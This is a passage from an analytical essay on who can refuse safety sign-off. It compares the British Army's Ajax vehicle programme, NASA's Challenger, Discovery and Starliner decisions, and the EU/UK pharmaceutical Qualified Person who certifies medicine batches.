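Ajax is a family of six types of tracked armoured vehicle. The Army ordered 589 vehicles from General Dynamics in 2014, and they were meant to enter service in 2017. Hansard's *Ajax Programme* records a January 2026 Commons debate in which the opening speaker recounted the programme's early history, drawing heavily on a 2022 report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending.

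The Army's trials team raised concerns about noise and vibration in late 2019, but these did not appear in the programme's quarterly reports until March 2021. Soldiers first reported symptoms of hearing loss in August 2020. General Dynamics had supplied the calculator used to limit how long crews could safely spend in the vehicle. It estimated their exposure from earlier trials rather than measuring it during each journey. In September 2020 scientists at the ministry's laboratory found an error in the company's measurements, which meant crews might have been overexposed. A notice halted all movement of the vehicles in June 2021, nine months later.

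So the people closest to the hazard objected early. The National Audit Office found that the ministry had known of the problem before soldiers reported injuries, though not how severe it might be, and that neither the Army nor the ministry's equipment organisation had properly passed the concerns on. The speaker's account does not identify a duty holder for the trials, or anyone who had accepted the crews' exposure in their own name. It is also unclear from the debate who issued the notice in 2021, or whether anyone had tried and failed to stop the trials sooner.

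The Ministry of Defence's *The Ajax Lessons Learned Review* reports that the ministry's health and safety review, in December 2021, found failings in how people had handled the trial crews' concerns and in the wider system for buying equipment. The Defence Secretary then asked a barrister, Clive Sheldon, to identify lessons for the ministry. His *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023) led to changes in the role of the senior responsible owner, the official who answers for delivering a major programme. Pollard told MPs in December 2025 that the ministry had carried out the report's recommendations and that leadership had greatly improved.

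These reforms made one person more clearly accountable for Ajax, but that person's job was to deliver the vehicle. The National Audit Office had already warned about the pressure to deliver, criticising the programme for putting too much weight on the target date for its next milestone and pressing ahead with technical problems unresolved. It also noted that the contract rewarded General Dynamics for production.

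### "Demonstrably safe to operate"

An Ajax squadron must reach initial operating capability before the Army can deploy it on operations. The programme met all the agreed criteria for this milestone on 23 July 2025, and Pollard (2026) listed safety among them in *Ajax Vehicles*. The Army declared the milestone on 15 September, but the government did not announce it until 5 November. The MP who opened the January debate said the September date became known only because it appeared on a cake in a General Dynamics promotional video.

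The minister was evidently uneasy. On the day before the announcement he took what Jonathan Simcock, who later reviewed the episode, called "the unusual step" of asking senior people for reassurance about safety. The accounts differ on who gave it:

- In one parliamentary answer, Pollard named the Chief of the General Staff, who heads the Army, and the acting National Armaments Director, who runs the buying of equipment.
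- In another, he named the Chief of the Defence Staff and the National Armaments Director.
- Simcock, as quoted by Felstead (2026), in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*, listed five people: the head of the Army and his deputy, the general commanding the Field Army, the armaments director and the programme's senior responsible owner.

These may be separate rounds of letters and conversations. Rupert Pearce had also just replaced Andy Start as armaments director, in October, according to Army Technology's *Ajax AFV labelled utter shambles as MP asks Pollard are you ashamed*. But it is remarkable that public accounts of such a prominent decision disagree on whose word the minister relied on.

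One note described the vehicle as "demonstrably safe to operate". Pollard also cited "rigorous trials and an assured safety process, including with the Health and Safety Executive", according to the UK Defence Journal's *Defence minister received assurances from chiefs Ajax was safe*. James Cartlidge, the Minister for Defence Procurement in the previous Conservative government, told the Commons in December 2025 that officials had also assured him the noise and vibration problems were over, and that he and Pollard had both "been misled". When the chair of the Defence Committee asked Pollard whether he had been told the truth or misled, Pollard declined to say, Forces News reported.

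A general who assures a minister that a vehicle is safe takes on less responsibility than a duty holder who accepts its risk. The duty holder decides to let soldiers use the vehicle, answers for that decision and must stop the activity if the vehicle turns out to be unsafe. In his statements to Parliament, Pollard describes the senior figures giving assurances but not accepting a risk, and he does not say whether anyone refused to sign. Several assurances add little safety if the people giving them have all read the same briefing.

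### Exercise Titan Storm

On 22 November 2025, seventeen days after the announcement, about 30 soldiers became ill while operating Ajax on Exercise Titan Storm on Salisbury Plain. The count later rose to 35, including two soldiers whose symptoms turned out to be unrelated. Investigators linked 23 of the 61 Ajax vehicles on the exercise to the cases.

Commanders stopped the exercise at once. In a written statement four days later, Pollard (2025) paused the use of Ajax for training and described the quick response as "an improved safety culture functioning as designed". The Defence Accident Investigation Branch later agreed that the response had been swift and had reduced the risk to others. The power to stop a running activity worked, but commanders used it only after dozens of people had symptoms, and nobody had publicly used the power to refuse beforehand.

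It is harder to establish whether there had been earlier warnings. Three exercises took place between July, when the programme met its criteria, and the announcement in November. On 1 January 2026 the MP who later opened the debate asked how many noise and vibration injuries had occurred between July and Titan Storm. The answer was due on 7 January, but he still had not received it a week later.

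### The findings of 2026

In December a soldier suffered a vibration injury during trials, and the minister halted those as well. On 22 January 2026 he withdrew the initial operating capability. *'Angry is an understatement'* (Markson, 2026) reported on a ministerial review of the advice given to ministers, officials and military leaders. The review found that the submissions were accurate in calling Ajax safe to operate but left out "the full breadth of known aggregated safety risk", especially past vibration injuries and the programme's history. People had raised problems, but these had not reached a high enough level.

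The review covered the advice given to military leaders as well as to ministers, so the generals who vouched for Ajax may themselves have been relying on incomplete summaries. This resembles the Nimrod safety case, in which each party was reassured by somebody else's check.

Pollard announced that the senior responsible owner, Chris Bowbrick, was "no longer in that role", and declined to discuss individual personnel matters. He gave oversight of the programme to Pearce, who held one of the offices Pollard had asked for reassurance in November. When Pollard explained the changes publicly, he did not say who had owned the safety risk, so it is hard to tell whether Bowbrick was the person who should have refused.

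The technical findings make the assurances look less absurd than they did in November, but in some ways more troubling. In a statement on 28 April, Pollard (2026) said the Army's investigators had found that noise and vibration were below the legal limits and that the symptoms had no single cause. The investigators blamed incorrect track tension, loose or missing bolts on the engine deck, uneven training and experience, cold, and poor air inside the vehicle. According to UK Parliament's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026), a panel of 51 outside experts agreed that Ajax was safe when crews operated and maintained it "within the correct parameters", and made 41 recommendations.

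Ajax could therefore be declared "safe to operate" and still make soldiers ill, because the vehicles on Salisbury Plain were not in the condition that the declaration assumed. Someone accepting the risk for the regiments on Titan Storm would have needed to ask whether those regiments could keep the tracks tensioned and the bolts tight during a winter exercise. A minister who asked whether the vehicle was safe was unlikely to find that out.

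Simcock's review, published on 30 November 2026, was harsher about the vehicle. Felstead quotes its conclusion that when the ministry declared the capability, quality was "well short of what would have been required for deployment on actual operations". The vehicles were unreliable and hard to operate and maintain. Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reports that Simcock found no evidence of leaders knowingly concealing safety concerns from ministers. He pointed instead to optimism, poor communication and failures to listen. Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, who commands the Army's land forces, accepted that "we did not listen well enough". The ministry added £2.2 billion to the budget, mostly for long-term support. Lynch's *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* (2026) puts the new total at £8.5 billion.

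Simcock also noted, "dispiritingly", that many of the shortcomings he found had been evident to Sheldon, although the programme's entire leadership had changed in between. He thought this suggested that the causes were cultural and systemic rather than the poor decisions of a few people. That weakens the case that naming a person will fix a safety problem.

A second reading of this history is that the ministry never tried the aviation model on Ajax. It changed who ran the programme, but the published accounts never describe a person outside the delivery effort whose signature the Army needed before soldiers got into the vehicles. If this reading is right, Ajax's failure is little evidence about whether the model works, though it does show that several very senior people can all endorse a decision without any of them clearly owning the risk. The second reading seems more convincing than the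 first, but it depends on the Army's internal appointments, and Pollard did not mention any duty holder for Ajax in his statements of November, April and July.

The ministry has now moved towards aviation's approach. In his April statement, Pollard promised "a common thread between design, maintenance and operation". He called the new safety approach "never before seen for an army land vehicle", as quoted in Soldier's *Ajax the show must go on*. Named people in the Army's chain of command will hold separate responsibilities for operating Ajax and for maintaining it, so that the wish to use the vehicle cannot override its upkeep. In aviation, by contrast, the same duty holder answers for both. Separating the roles gives the maintainer some independence from a commander who wants to train, but the two will still belong to the same chain of command. Pollard did not say whether the maintainer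 could keep a vehicle off an exercise, or who would decide if the two disagreed. Limited training has since resumed.

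## NASA's launch signatures, from Challenger to Starliner

*Who Can Say No?* takes as its model NASA's launch poll, in which a single "no-go" is popularly said to keep the rocket on the ground. This is roughly true in the last hours of a countdown, when controllers compare their readings with limits engineers set in advance. It is much less true of the reviews in the preceding weeks and days, when NASA officials decide whether a known fault is serious enough to stop a flight.

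### Challenger's clean paperwork

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol had built.

Under NASA's formal procedure for certifying a shuttle as fit to fly, contractors certified their hardware in writing to the agency's project managers. The managers reported to the head of the shuttle programme, who reported to a final review chaired by the associate administrator for space flight. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that, in a procedural sense, NASA had followed this process. Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice-president for boosters, signed his company's certificate on 9 January. Neither the certificate nor the several inches of paperwork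 from the later reviews mentioned any trouble with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints.

NASA's booster managers had known for months that hot gas was damaging O-rings. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, imposed a launch constraint, which required his office to deal with the problem before each flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, and Jesse Moore, the associate administrator, did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

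The constraint should still have come up in Challenger's review, and Mulloy explained at a later hearing of the Rogers Commission why it had not. In December 1985 Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager who would refuse to sign for Challenger's launch seven weeks later, wrote to NASA proposing that it stop tracking O-ring erosion as an open problem. Mulloy disagreed, but the staff who ran the tracking system marked the problem closed by mistake, and nobody raised it.

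NASA also held a final readiness meeting on 25 January, where McDonald represented Thiokol. Such meetings ended with a poll of the contractors, and no technical problems came up at this one. Thiokol's engineers learned two days later how cold the launch would be.

### The teleconference

High winds forced NASA to postpone the launch on 27 January. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the new launch time the next morning. On the coldest earlier launch, a year before, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Engineers afterwards found jet-black soot between the two rings in some joints, which meant that hot gas had got past the first seal.

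The joints were vulnerable for a fraction of a second at ignition, when rising pressure flexed the metal and opened a gap that the first ring had to move across and close. Roger Boisjoly, a seal engineer at Thiokol, said tests suggested that the second ring could serve as a backup for about the first 170 milliseconds, but that a good seal was unlikely after that. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly, so cold might delay sealing beyond that point. Boisjoly compared the difference to trying to "shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge".

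That evening the engineers presented their evidence by telephone from Utah to NASA staff at Marshall and at the launch site, Kennedy Space Center. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F. When Mulloy asked Kilminster for his recommendation, Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

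George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. That gave the contractor a veto, at least for the moment. It also meant that the surest way to launch on time was for Thiokol to change its mind.

Some evidence supported Mulloy. The second-worst leak of soot had come from a launch at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause, and boosters fired on the ground at temperatures as low as 36°F had shown no leaks. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch limit the night before a flight, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the limit might delay the shuttle until April.

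A Marshall manager at Kennedy thought the mornings would be warm enough by Thursday, only two days after the planned launch. But according to McDonald's (1986) notes of the evening, Mulloy also said that a 53°F limit would keep NASA from ever reaching 24 launches a year, because many launches were early in the morning. A refusal that delayed one launch by two days could therefore set the programme back much further if it became a rule, which probably explains why the argument was so fierce.

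Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, reviewed the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw they were making no progress. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then made the decision. Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts, but Boisjoly said nobody asked the engineers for their vote.

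When the teleconference resumed, Kilminster recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy denied that NASA had told the company to reconsider.

### Having to prove that it would fail

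Contractors normally had to convince NASA that their hardware was ready. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that reviewers at Marshall had questioned him hard over very minor defects, which he found unpleasant but right. But on 27 January, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He admitted that he did not notice the change until days later.

The engineers could not have proved that the joints would fail. When NASA staff asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he had no data to do so and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that even a proof of failure would have been mostly wrong, because five of the six joints in Challenger's two boosters held.

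The evidence for launching was weak too. McDonald told NASA that the ground tests proved little, because workers had filled holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings and had kept the boosters in a heated building until about six hours before firing. He could argue that nobody had shown the seals would work without having to show that they would fail. Thiokol gave "inconclusive" data as its reason for going ahead. Under the usual burden of proof, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait, as it would be for a British military duty holder, who must be able to demonstrate that a risk is low enough.

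### What McDonald refused to sign

Hardy asked Thiokol to put its new recommendation in writing. McDonald, the company's senior representative at Kennedy, told Mulloy that he would not sign it and that it would have to come from the plant in Utah. Kilminster, McDonald's boss, signed it and faxed it before midnight.

NPR's obituary *Remembering Allan McDonald* describes signing an official form as McDonald's job and his refusal as a choice between the astronauts' lives and his career. His 1986 testimony to the Rogers Commission was more modest. McDonald thought the duty to sign would fall to him because he was at the launch site, but he said a written statement was unusual so late, when contractors normally gave their approval orally. He rejected press reports that his boss had overruled him: "I chose not to sign that. He didn't overrule me." He believed the engineers who had the data should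 decide. Mulloy said Kilminster signed all the flight-readiness paperwork anyway.

McDonald could therefore refuse to sign, but NASA only needed a signature from someone at Thiokol, and his boss was willing to give one. Nobody had to override McDonald or explain why he was bypassed.

He kept arguing after the teleconference. He told the NASA managers that he would cancel the launch because of the O-rings, the ice on the pad, and rough seas that had driven off the booster recovery ships. He said he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. They replied that these were not his problems, but that they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity. Aldrich heard about the ice and the ships that night, but not about the O-rings.

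McDonald had assumed that the O-ring dispute would go up the chain too. But Reinartz had decided not to refer it to Aldrich, and Mulloy thought that it belonged at his own level and that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it. General Donald Kutyna, another member of the commission, told Mulloy that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

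One of McDonald's own remarks may also have weakened the objection. During the teleconference he said that cold affected the first O-ring more than the second, which was in a better position to seal. He meant it as something to check before choosing a safe temperature, but Hardy took it as support for launching.

The launch team could not catch the problem on the morning of the flight because NASA had no launch limit for joint temperature. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the commission that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of Thiokol's concern. He also said he would have expected the limit to be in the launch criteria, which his team used for most such decisions. A written limit would have stopped the Challenger launch without anyone needing the courage to object the night before, though someone would have had to propose it months earlier and accept its effect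 on the schedule.

Twelve days after the accident, a NASA official told a closed hearing of the commission that Thiokol had raised concerns but had approved the launch. McDonald, who was sitting at the back, put up his hand and said that Thiokol had first recommended against it. Thiokol then demoted him, according to NPR. The company's chairman later said it had moved him to a job with less direct contact with NASA to avoid friction, and denied any intention to punish him. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, introduced a resolution that threatened to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts over its treatment of McDonald. Thiokol relented, promoted him to vice-president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints, which worked when shuttle flights resumed in 1988. He stayed at the company until 2001.

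His career recovered because a presidential commission and members of Congress supported him. A manager who refuses to sign for a launch that then succeeds is unlikely to get support from either.

### An authority outside the programme

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had punched a hole in its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers cancelled the request, so nobody had the evidence that might have supported a firm objection.

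The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that NASA's safety organisation still lacked independence and authority, and that managers deferred to layers of regulations rather than to the fundamentals of safety. The board had expected NASA to have replaced the weak "silent safety" system that the Rogers Commission had criticised.

The board wanted to take technical decisions away from the people responsible for cost and schedule. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." For a programme manager who is behind schedule, granting a waiver is often the easiest solution, and Mulloy had been able both to impose the O-ring constraint and to lift it.

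In a recommendation reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the board called for an independent technical authority that alone could waive technical standards. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's budget or timetable. Its powers would have made a difference in 1986, because Marshall had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly and so no reports of it went up to Aldrich's office through the channel designed for them.

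NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority before shuttles flew again. The group that checked NASA's preparations thought the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to a report carried by SpaceRef.

Today NASA has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. Their staff report and are funded separately from the programmes they check. Under NPR 7120.5, NASA's rules for managing its programmes, a programme manager can accept a serious risk only after the relevant technical authority has agreed that it is acceptable. If the risk is to human life, the people who will take it, or their representative, must also consent.

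Anyone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or lodge a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts, their positions and their reasons, and take them to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as the NASA administrator. This process would have helped with the main failure of communication in 1986, because Reinartz could not have kept a formal dissent from Aldrich without breaking the rules. But someone would have had to lodge one, and nobody on the teleconference spoke when Reinartz asked for disagreement.

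The programme cannot overrule the technical authority, which is what the board had wanted, but the administrator can. If the technical authority and the programme manager cannot agree, the dispute also goes up the chain, and the manager may "proceed at risk" in the meantime as long as the next level of the technical authority knows.

### Two no-go votes on Discovery

NASA's second shuttle flight after Columbia, STS-121, tested this arrangement in June 2006. Engineers had removed some foam from the fuel tank but left the 37 "ice/frost ramps", foam pieces of about a pound and a half each that covered brackets on the outside. If a large enough piece came off during launch, it could damage the shuttle Discovery as foam had damaged Columbia.

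The engineers had tried to redesign the ramps. Spaceflight Now reported that a large chunk of the new design blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old one shed only a little foam under similar conditions. According to SpaceNews, the engineers could not agree on what to do, and in April NASA administrator Michael Griffin settled the matter by announcing that Discovery would fly with the old ramps while work on a better design continued. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's chief safety officer, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, opposed the decision.

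They opposed it again at the flight readiness review, which ended on 17 June. Kestenbaum (2006) reported that about 20 senior officials voted at the end of the meeting and only O'Connor and Scolese said "no go". Spaceflight Now reported that both also declined to concur with the launch when they signed the certificate of flight readiness. The mission was the first shuttle flight with a hazard that NASA had formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

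Two days after the review, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) confirmed the disagreement in a joint statement, *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*. They said NASA should redesign the ramps before the flight because foam might still come off, but they added, "We believe that our crew can safely return from this mission."

The second sentence explains why O'Connor and Scolese did not take the dispute any further. They voted against the launch but said they did not object to Griffin's decision to go ahead, because they thought the foam threatened the shuttle more than the people in it. *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports their explanation that if the crew found serious damage in orbit, they could shelter on the International Space Station while NASA launched another shuttle to fetch them.

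Griffin overruled them for two reasons. He disagreed with the hazard's rating of "probable/catastrophic", according to *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (Harwood, 2006). He was also working to President George W. Bush's 2010 deadline for finishing the space station and retiring the shuttle. Spaceflight Now quoted him as saying that, to meet it, "we're going to have to take some programmatic risks". He meant risks to the shuttle and the station programme, not to the crew.

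The distinction was reasonable, but much depended on it. A rescue would have required the crew to find the damage in time, the station to support extra people for weeks, and a second shuttle to launch with the same kind of foam on its tank. O'Connor and Scolese evidently found this plan good enough. If they had not, Griffin would have found it much harder to dismiss a formal disagreement over the lives of the crew. Nobody can tell from what happened whether he would have gone ahead.

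Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. One safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right about the risk, because O'Connor and Scolese had not predicted that this flight would fail. Even if the chance of losing the shuttle had been one in twenty, it would very probably have returned safely.

The two refusals did not stop the launch, even though Scolese led the technical authority that NASA had created after Columbia. They did put the disagreement on record before the flight and oblige Griffin to defend his decision in public under his own name. No senior official had to do that for Challenger, because the contractor had withdrawn its objection by midnight. The dissenters were also treated differently. O'Connor remained NASA's safety chief until 2011, and Scolese became associate administrator in 2007 and ran the agency for several months in 2009. Both already held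 senior posts at headquarters when they refused, whereas McDonald worked for a contractor that wanted to keep its customer.

Griffin had announced his choice in April, two months before the review, so everyone in the room knew the likely outcome. A "no-go" may be easier to give when the voter does not expect it to stop the flight, and it can also protect the voter's reputation if the flight goes wrong. But O'Connor and Scolese had objected since the spring and explained in detail what would make the flight acceptable to them, which suggests that they took the vote seriously.

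### Bringing Starliner back empty

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024. Several thrusters failed on the way, and the capsule temporarily lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. NASA extended the planned 8-to-14-day mission while engineers studied the flight data and tested thrusters in New Mexico.

On 24 August NASA announced that Starliner would return without its crew. Officials said every NASA organisation they had polled favoured this, though Boeing still believed its capsule could carry the astronauts safely. Starliner landed in New Mexico in September, after 93 days in space. Wilmore and Williams came home the following March in a capsule built by Boeing's competitor SpaceX.

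This is the only one of the four cases in which doubts about safety prevailed. The engineers did not have to prove that the thrusters would fail on the way home, because nobody could explain the earlier failures well enough to rule out more, and NASA had another spacecraft to use. Using it was expensive and embarrassing, but NASA did not have to abandon the mission or leave the astronauts in danger. Having a second capsule probably helped the doubters as much as any rule about dissent did.

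The safe landing did not show that the caution was unnecessary, just as Discovery's landing had not shown that the risk Griffin took was small. The later investigation found that the decision had been much less orderly than its result suggested.

NASA commissioned an independent team in February 2025 and published its report on 19 February 2026. The team blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, leadership mistakes and cultural breakdown. According to an excerpt quoted by Roberto (2026), leaders at Boeing and in NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which buys flights from private companies, had communicated "a posture of risk acceptance" that divided the joint team. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* adds that colleagues saw those leaders as dismissive of dissent. NASA staff outside the programme felt excluded from critical decisions, while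 programme staff felt overwhelmed by outside advice. SpaceQ also lists chaotic meeting schedules and unclear roles among the mission's problems.

NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, and officials feared that Boeing might withdraw. The investigators described a "reluctance to challenge Boeing's interpretations and failure to act on engineering concerns", as quoted by Roulette. NASA hesitated to press its contractor over Starliner, whereas at Challenger the contractor had given way to please NASA. In both cases people had a commercial reason to accept the more reassuring reading of the data. Jared Isaacman, NASA's current administrator, acknowledged that the goal of having two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and immediately after the mission.

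These findings also complicate the case for a separate technical authority. NASA had had one for almost twenty years by then, with a written procedure for dissent, and people still felt that leaders were dismissing their objections. The separation may still have helped. Organisations outside the programme took part in the August decision, and the report's complaint that they had felt excluded earlier points to the programme not having used them enough. It is hard to tell whether the separation helped without knowing who changed their mind over the summer, and why.

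NASA did not declare a mishap or a "high visibility close call" while Starliner was in orbit. Either declaration would have passed responsibility for the investigation to NASA's safety office. Charles Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's outside Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said the lack of a declaration led to an excessively long period in which "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear", as quoted in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. People could object, but it was not clear whose decision they were objecting to. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, in February 2026, 20 months after the thrusters failed.

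## The Qualified Person who certifies each batch of medicine

In the European Union and the UK, a manufacturer may not normally sell a batch of medicine until a named specialist, the Qualified Person, has certified it. This rule would make it hard to repeat the confusion over who owned the decision in the Starliner case. Among roles in other industries, this one is closest in form to approving AI models one release at a time, because the Qualified Person makes a new decision about every batch. But the job is narrower than a duty holder's, because the Qualified Person certifies that a batch matches what the regulator approved and does not decide whether the medicine's risks are worth taking.

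### The law and its recent reform

In the EU, *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) makes the Qualified Person responsible for ensuring that the manufacturer has made and checked each batch lawfully and in line with the marketing authorisation. This authorisation is the regulator's approval of the medicine, and covers its ingredients, how the company makes it and the tests each batch must pass. The directive also requires a company to have at least one Qualified Person at its disposal before it can get permission to manufacture medicines.

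The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's quality rules for medicine factories (its guide to good manufacturing practice), describes the procedure in detail. In the UK, *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* create a very similar role, but a manufacturer does not need a Qualified Person for "special" medicines, which are unlicensed products for individual patients' needs. Nor does it need one for products that the regulator has authorised temporarily, for example during an epidemic, unless the regulator attaches a condition requiring one. The British military also relaxes its ordinary sign-off in an emergency, but there the commander who wants to act can make the decision, whereas the regulator sets the terms for temporarily authorised medicines.

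On 25 November 2026, the European Parliament approved a new directive that rewrites EU medicines law. It enters into force on 23 December, but most of it will not apply until December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines.

The EU's pharmaceutical reform leaves the role largely intact. The compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in February 2026 requires Qualified Persons to live and work in the EU and to have practical experience suited to the types of product they certify. When companies make or test medicines partly at small "decentralised" sites, a Qualified Person at a central site will answer for those sites and must audit them regularly, with some visits in person. A trade article, *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, says the new qualification conditions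 "do not bring a real relief", presumably for companies that had hoped for a wider choice of candidates.

### Who may sign

In the UK, *Schedule 7 Qualified persons* (2022) requires Qualified Persons to have a degree or other formal qualification in one of several subjects, such as pharmaceutical chemistry or veterinary medicine. They also need practical experience. The company chooses the person but can rely on a professional body, such as the Royal Pharmaceutical Society or the Royal Society of Chemistry, to confirm that one of its members is eligible.

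Before a new Qualified Person takes over, the company must send the regulator that person's name, address and qualifications. The company may not let anybody else do the job. After hearing from both the company and the individual, the regulator can bar someone who is not properly qualified or who performs the duties badly.

A licence holder with the right qualifications may act as their own Qualified Person. That may be sensible in a very small business, but it means the person who decides whether to hold back a batch loses money by doing so.

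### What the signature covers

The Qualified Person signs a statement that the manufacturer carried out every stage "in full compliance" with good manufacturing practice and the marketing authorisation. Only a Qualified Person can certify a batch, but others can do most of the checking behind the certificate.

The European Commission lists only three things that the Qualified Person must personally ensure, all of them administrative. The site's licence must permit the certification, the company must have met any extra national requirements, and the certification must go into a register. Inspectors can ask to see that register for at least five years.

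The Qualified Person is responsible for another 21 matters but may delegate the work to trained staff or outside firms. These include most of what a patient would think of as checking the medicine, such as confirming that the ingredients meet their specifications, that the laboratory results fall within the limits, and that any odd result was investigated thoroughly enough. The Commission accepts that Qualified Persons have to rely on the factory's quality system, but expects them to have continuing assurance that this reliance is justified.

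Many people therefore contribute to one certificate, and the annex requires them to record who is responsible for what. If one EU factory makes the tablets and another packs them, the first factory's Qualified Person signs a confirmation of that factory's work. The Qualified Person who certifies the finished batch can take full responsibility or share it with the other signatory. If they share it, all parties must formally agree to a document that sets out the division, including who assesses the effect of a fault. Such a document makes it harder to claim afterwards that reading a report was someone else's job, though it might not have made anyone read the Nimrod reports.

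The certificate does not cover whether the medicine is safe enough to be worth taking. The company that holds the marketing authorisation is ultimately responsible for that, and the regulator weighed the benefits against the harms when it approved the product. Suppose the regulator approved a heart drug knowing that it would cause a fatal reaction in one patient in 50,000. Every perfectly made batch carries that risk, and the Qualified Person can properly certify them all because others have already accepted it.

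### A batch with an overheated dryer

Suppose a factory makes 500,000 blood-pressure tablets. The marketing authorisation requires workers to dry the powder at no more than 60°C, and allows the finished tablets to contain up to 0.5% of a particular impurity. A faulty sensor lets the dryer reach 70°C for 20 minutes. The operator notices and records the overheating, but by then the powder is dry, and the factory presses and packs the tablets.

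The Qualified Person receives the production record, a report on the fault and the laboratory results. The impurity is at 0.3%, which is within the limit but above the roughly 0.1% found in earlier batches. The tablets stay in quarantine, behind a physical barrier or a block in the stock-control system. The batch cannot go on the market until the Qualified Person certifies it, so they do not have to persuade anyone to stop its release.

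Under the European Commission's rules, a Qualified Person may consider certifying a batch after an unexpected deviation only if the ingredients, packaging and finished medicine all meet their registered specifications. An impurity level of 0.6% would have ruled out certification, however harmless the Qualified Person thought it. At 0.3%, they have to use their judgement. The company should investigate the fault thoroughly and correct its cause, and a formal risk assessment has to show that any effect on the batch's quality, safety or efficacy is negligible.

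The Qualified Person can therefore ask why the impurity tripled, and whether the heat might have produced something the usual tests do not look for. They might also want to know how long the sensor had been faulty, since that could affect batches already on sale. They can ask the laboratory to test more tablets, but if a hot spot in the dryer spoiled one tablet in 100 and the laboratory tested 20 individually, it would have about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of finding no spoiled tablets. A clean result would be weak evidence, so the dryer's temperature record matters as much as the laboratory's figures.

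The Qualified Person does not have to repeat other people's work. They can rely on the laboratory's measurements, the engineers' account of the sensor and confirmation from a Qualified Person at another site. They can also rely on an outside auditor's report about a supplier, but they should ensure that somebody has assessed and approved it in writing. If the audit found something critical to the product's quality, they should know about it before they certify the batch.

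If the engineers trace the fault and show that the drug is stable well above 70°C, the Qualified Person can certify the batch. They might also have the company store some tablets and retest them over time. If nobody can explain the extra impurity, the Qualified Person should refuse, because nobody can show that its effect is negligible. The unexplained fault in Starliner's thrusters similarly counted against going ahead when NASA's engineers considered it.

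Managers might want to keep the higher temperature because it dries the powder faster. They would then have to ask the regulator to change the marketing authorisation, since a planned deviation is no longer unexpected.

The certificate's wording is awkward in this case because the Qualified Person would certify "full compliance" for a batch that overheated. The explanation would be in the deviation report, which few people outside the factory will read.

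### What protects a refusal

The factory manager can argue with the Qualified Person, pay for more tests or point out that hospitals are running short. But the company cannot lawfully sell the batch without a certificate, and the manager cannot sign one without also being a Qualified Person for that manufacturer. By contrast, Allan McDonald's refusal to sign for Challenger's boosters achieved little because his boss could sign instead.

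A company may have several Qualified Persons, however, and Annex 16 does not forbid a manager from taking a refused batch to another one. The second person would have to consider the overheated dryer, because whoever certifies a batch must take account of any deviation that could affect compliance, but they might not learn that a colleague had refused. The European Commission requires a register of certifications but not of refusals.

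The choice of substitute is still limited. The second person must work for a manufacturer or importer described in the marketing authorisation, and in the UK the company must already have given the regulator their name. A company that wanted someone more willing to sign would have to recruit them in advance.

Refusing to certify a batch may also put the Qualified Person's job at risk. The 2001 directive makes them responsible for each batch "without prejudice to his relationship" with the manufacturer, so an employer's instruction does not excuse a bad certificate. But that phrase does not stop the employer from dismissing them. The company must give them the means to do the job, which in the UK includes the necessary staff, premises and equipment.

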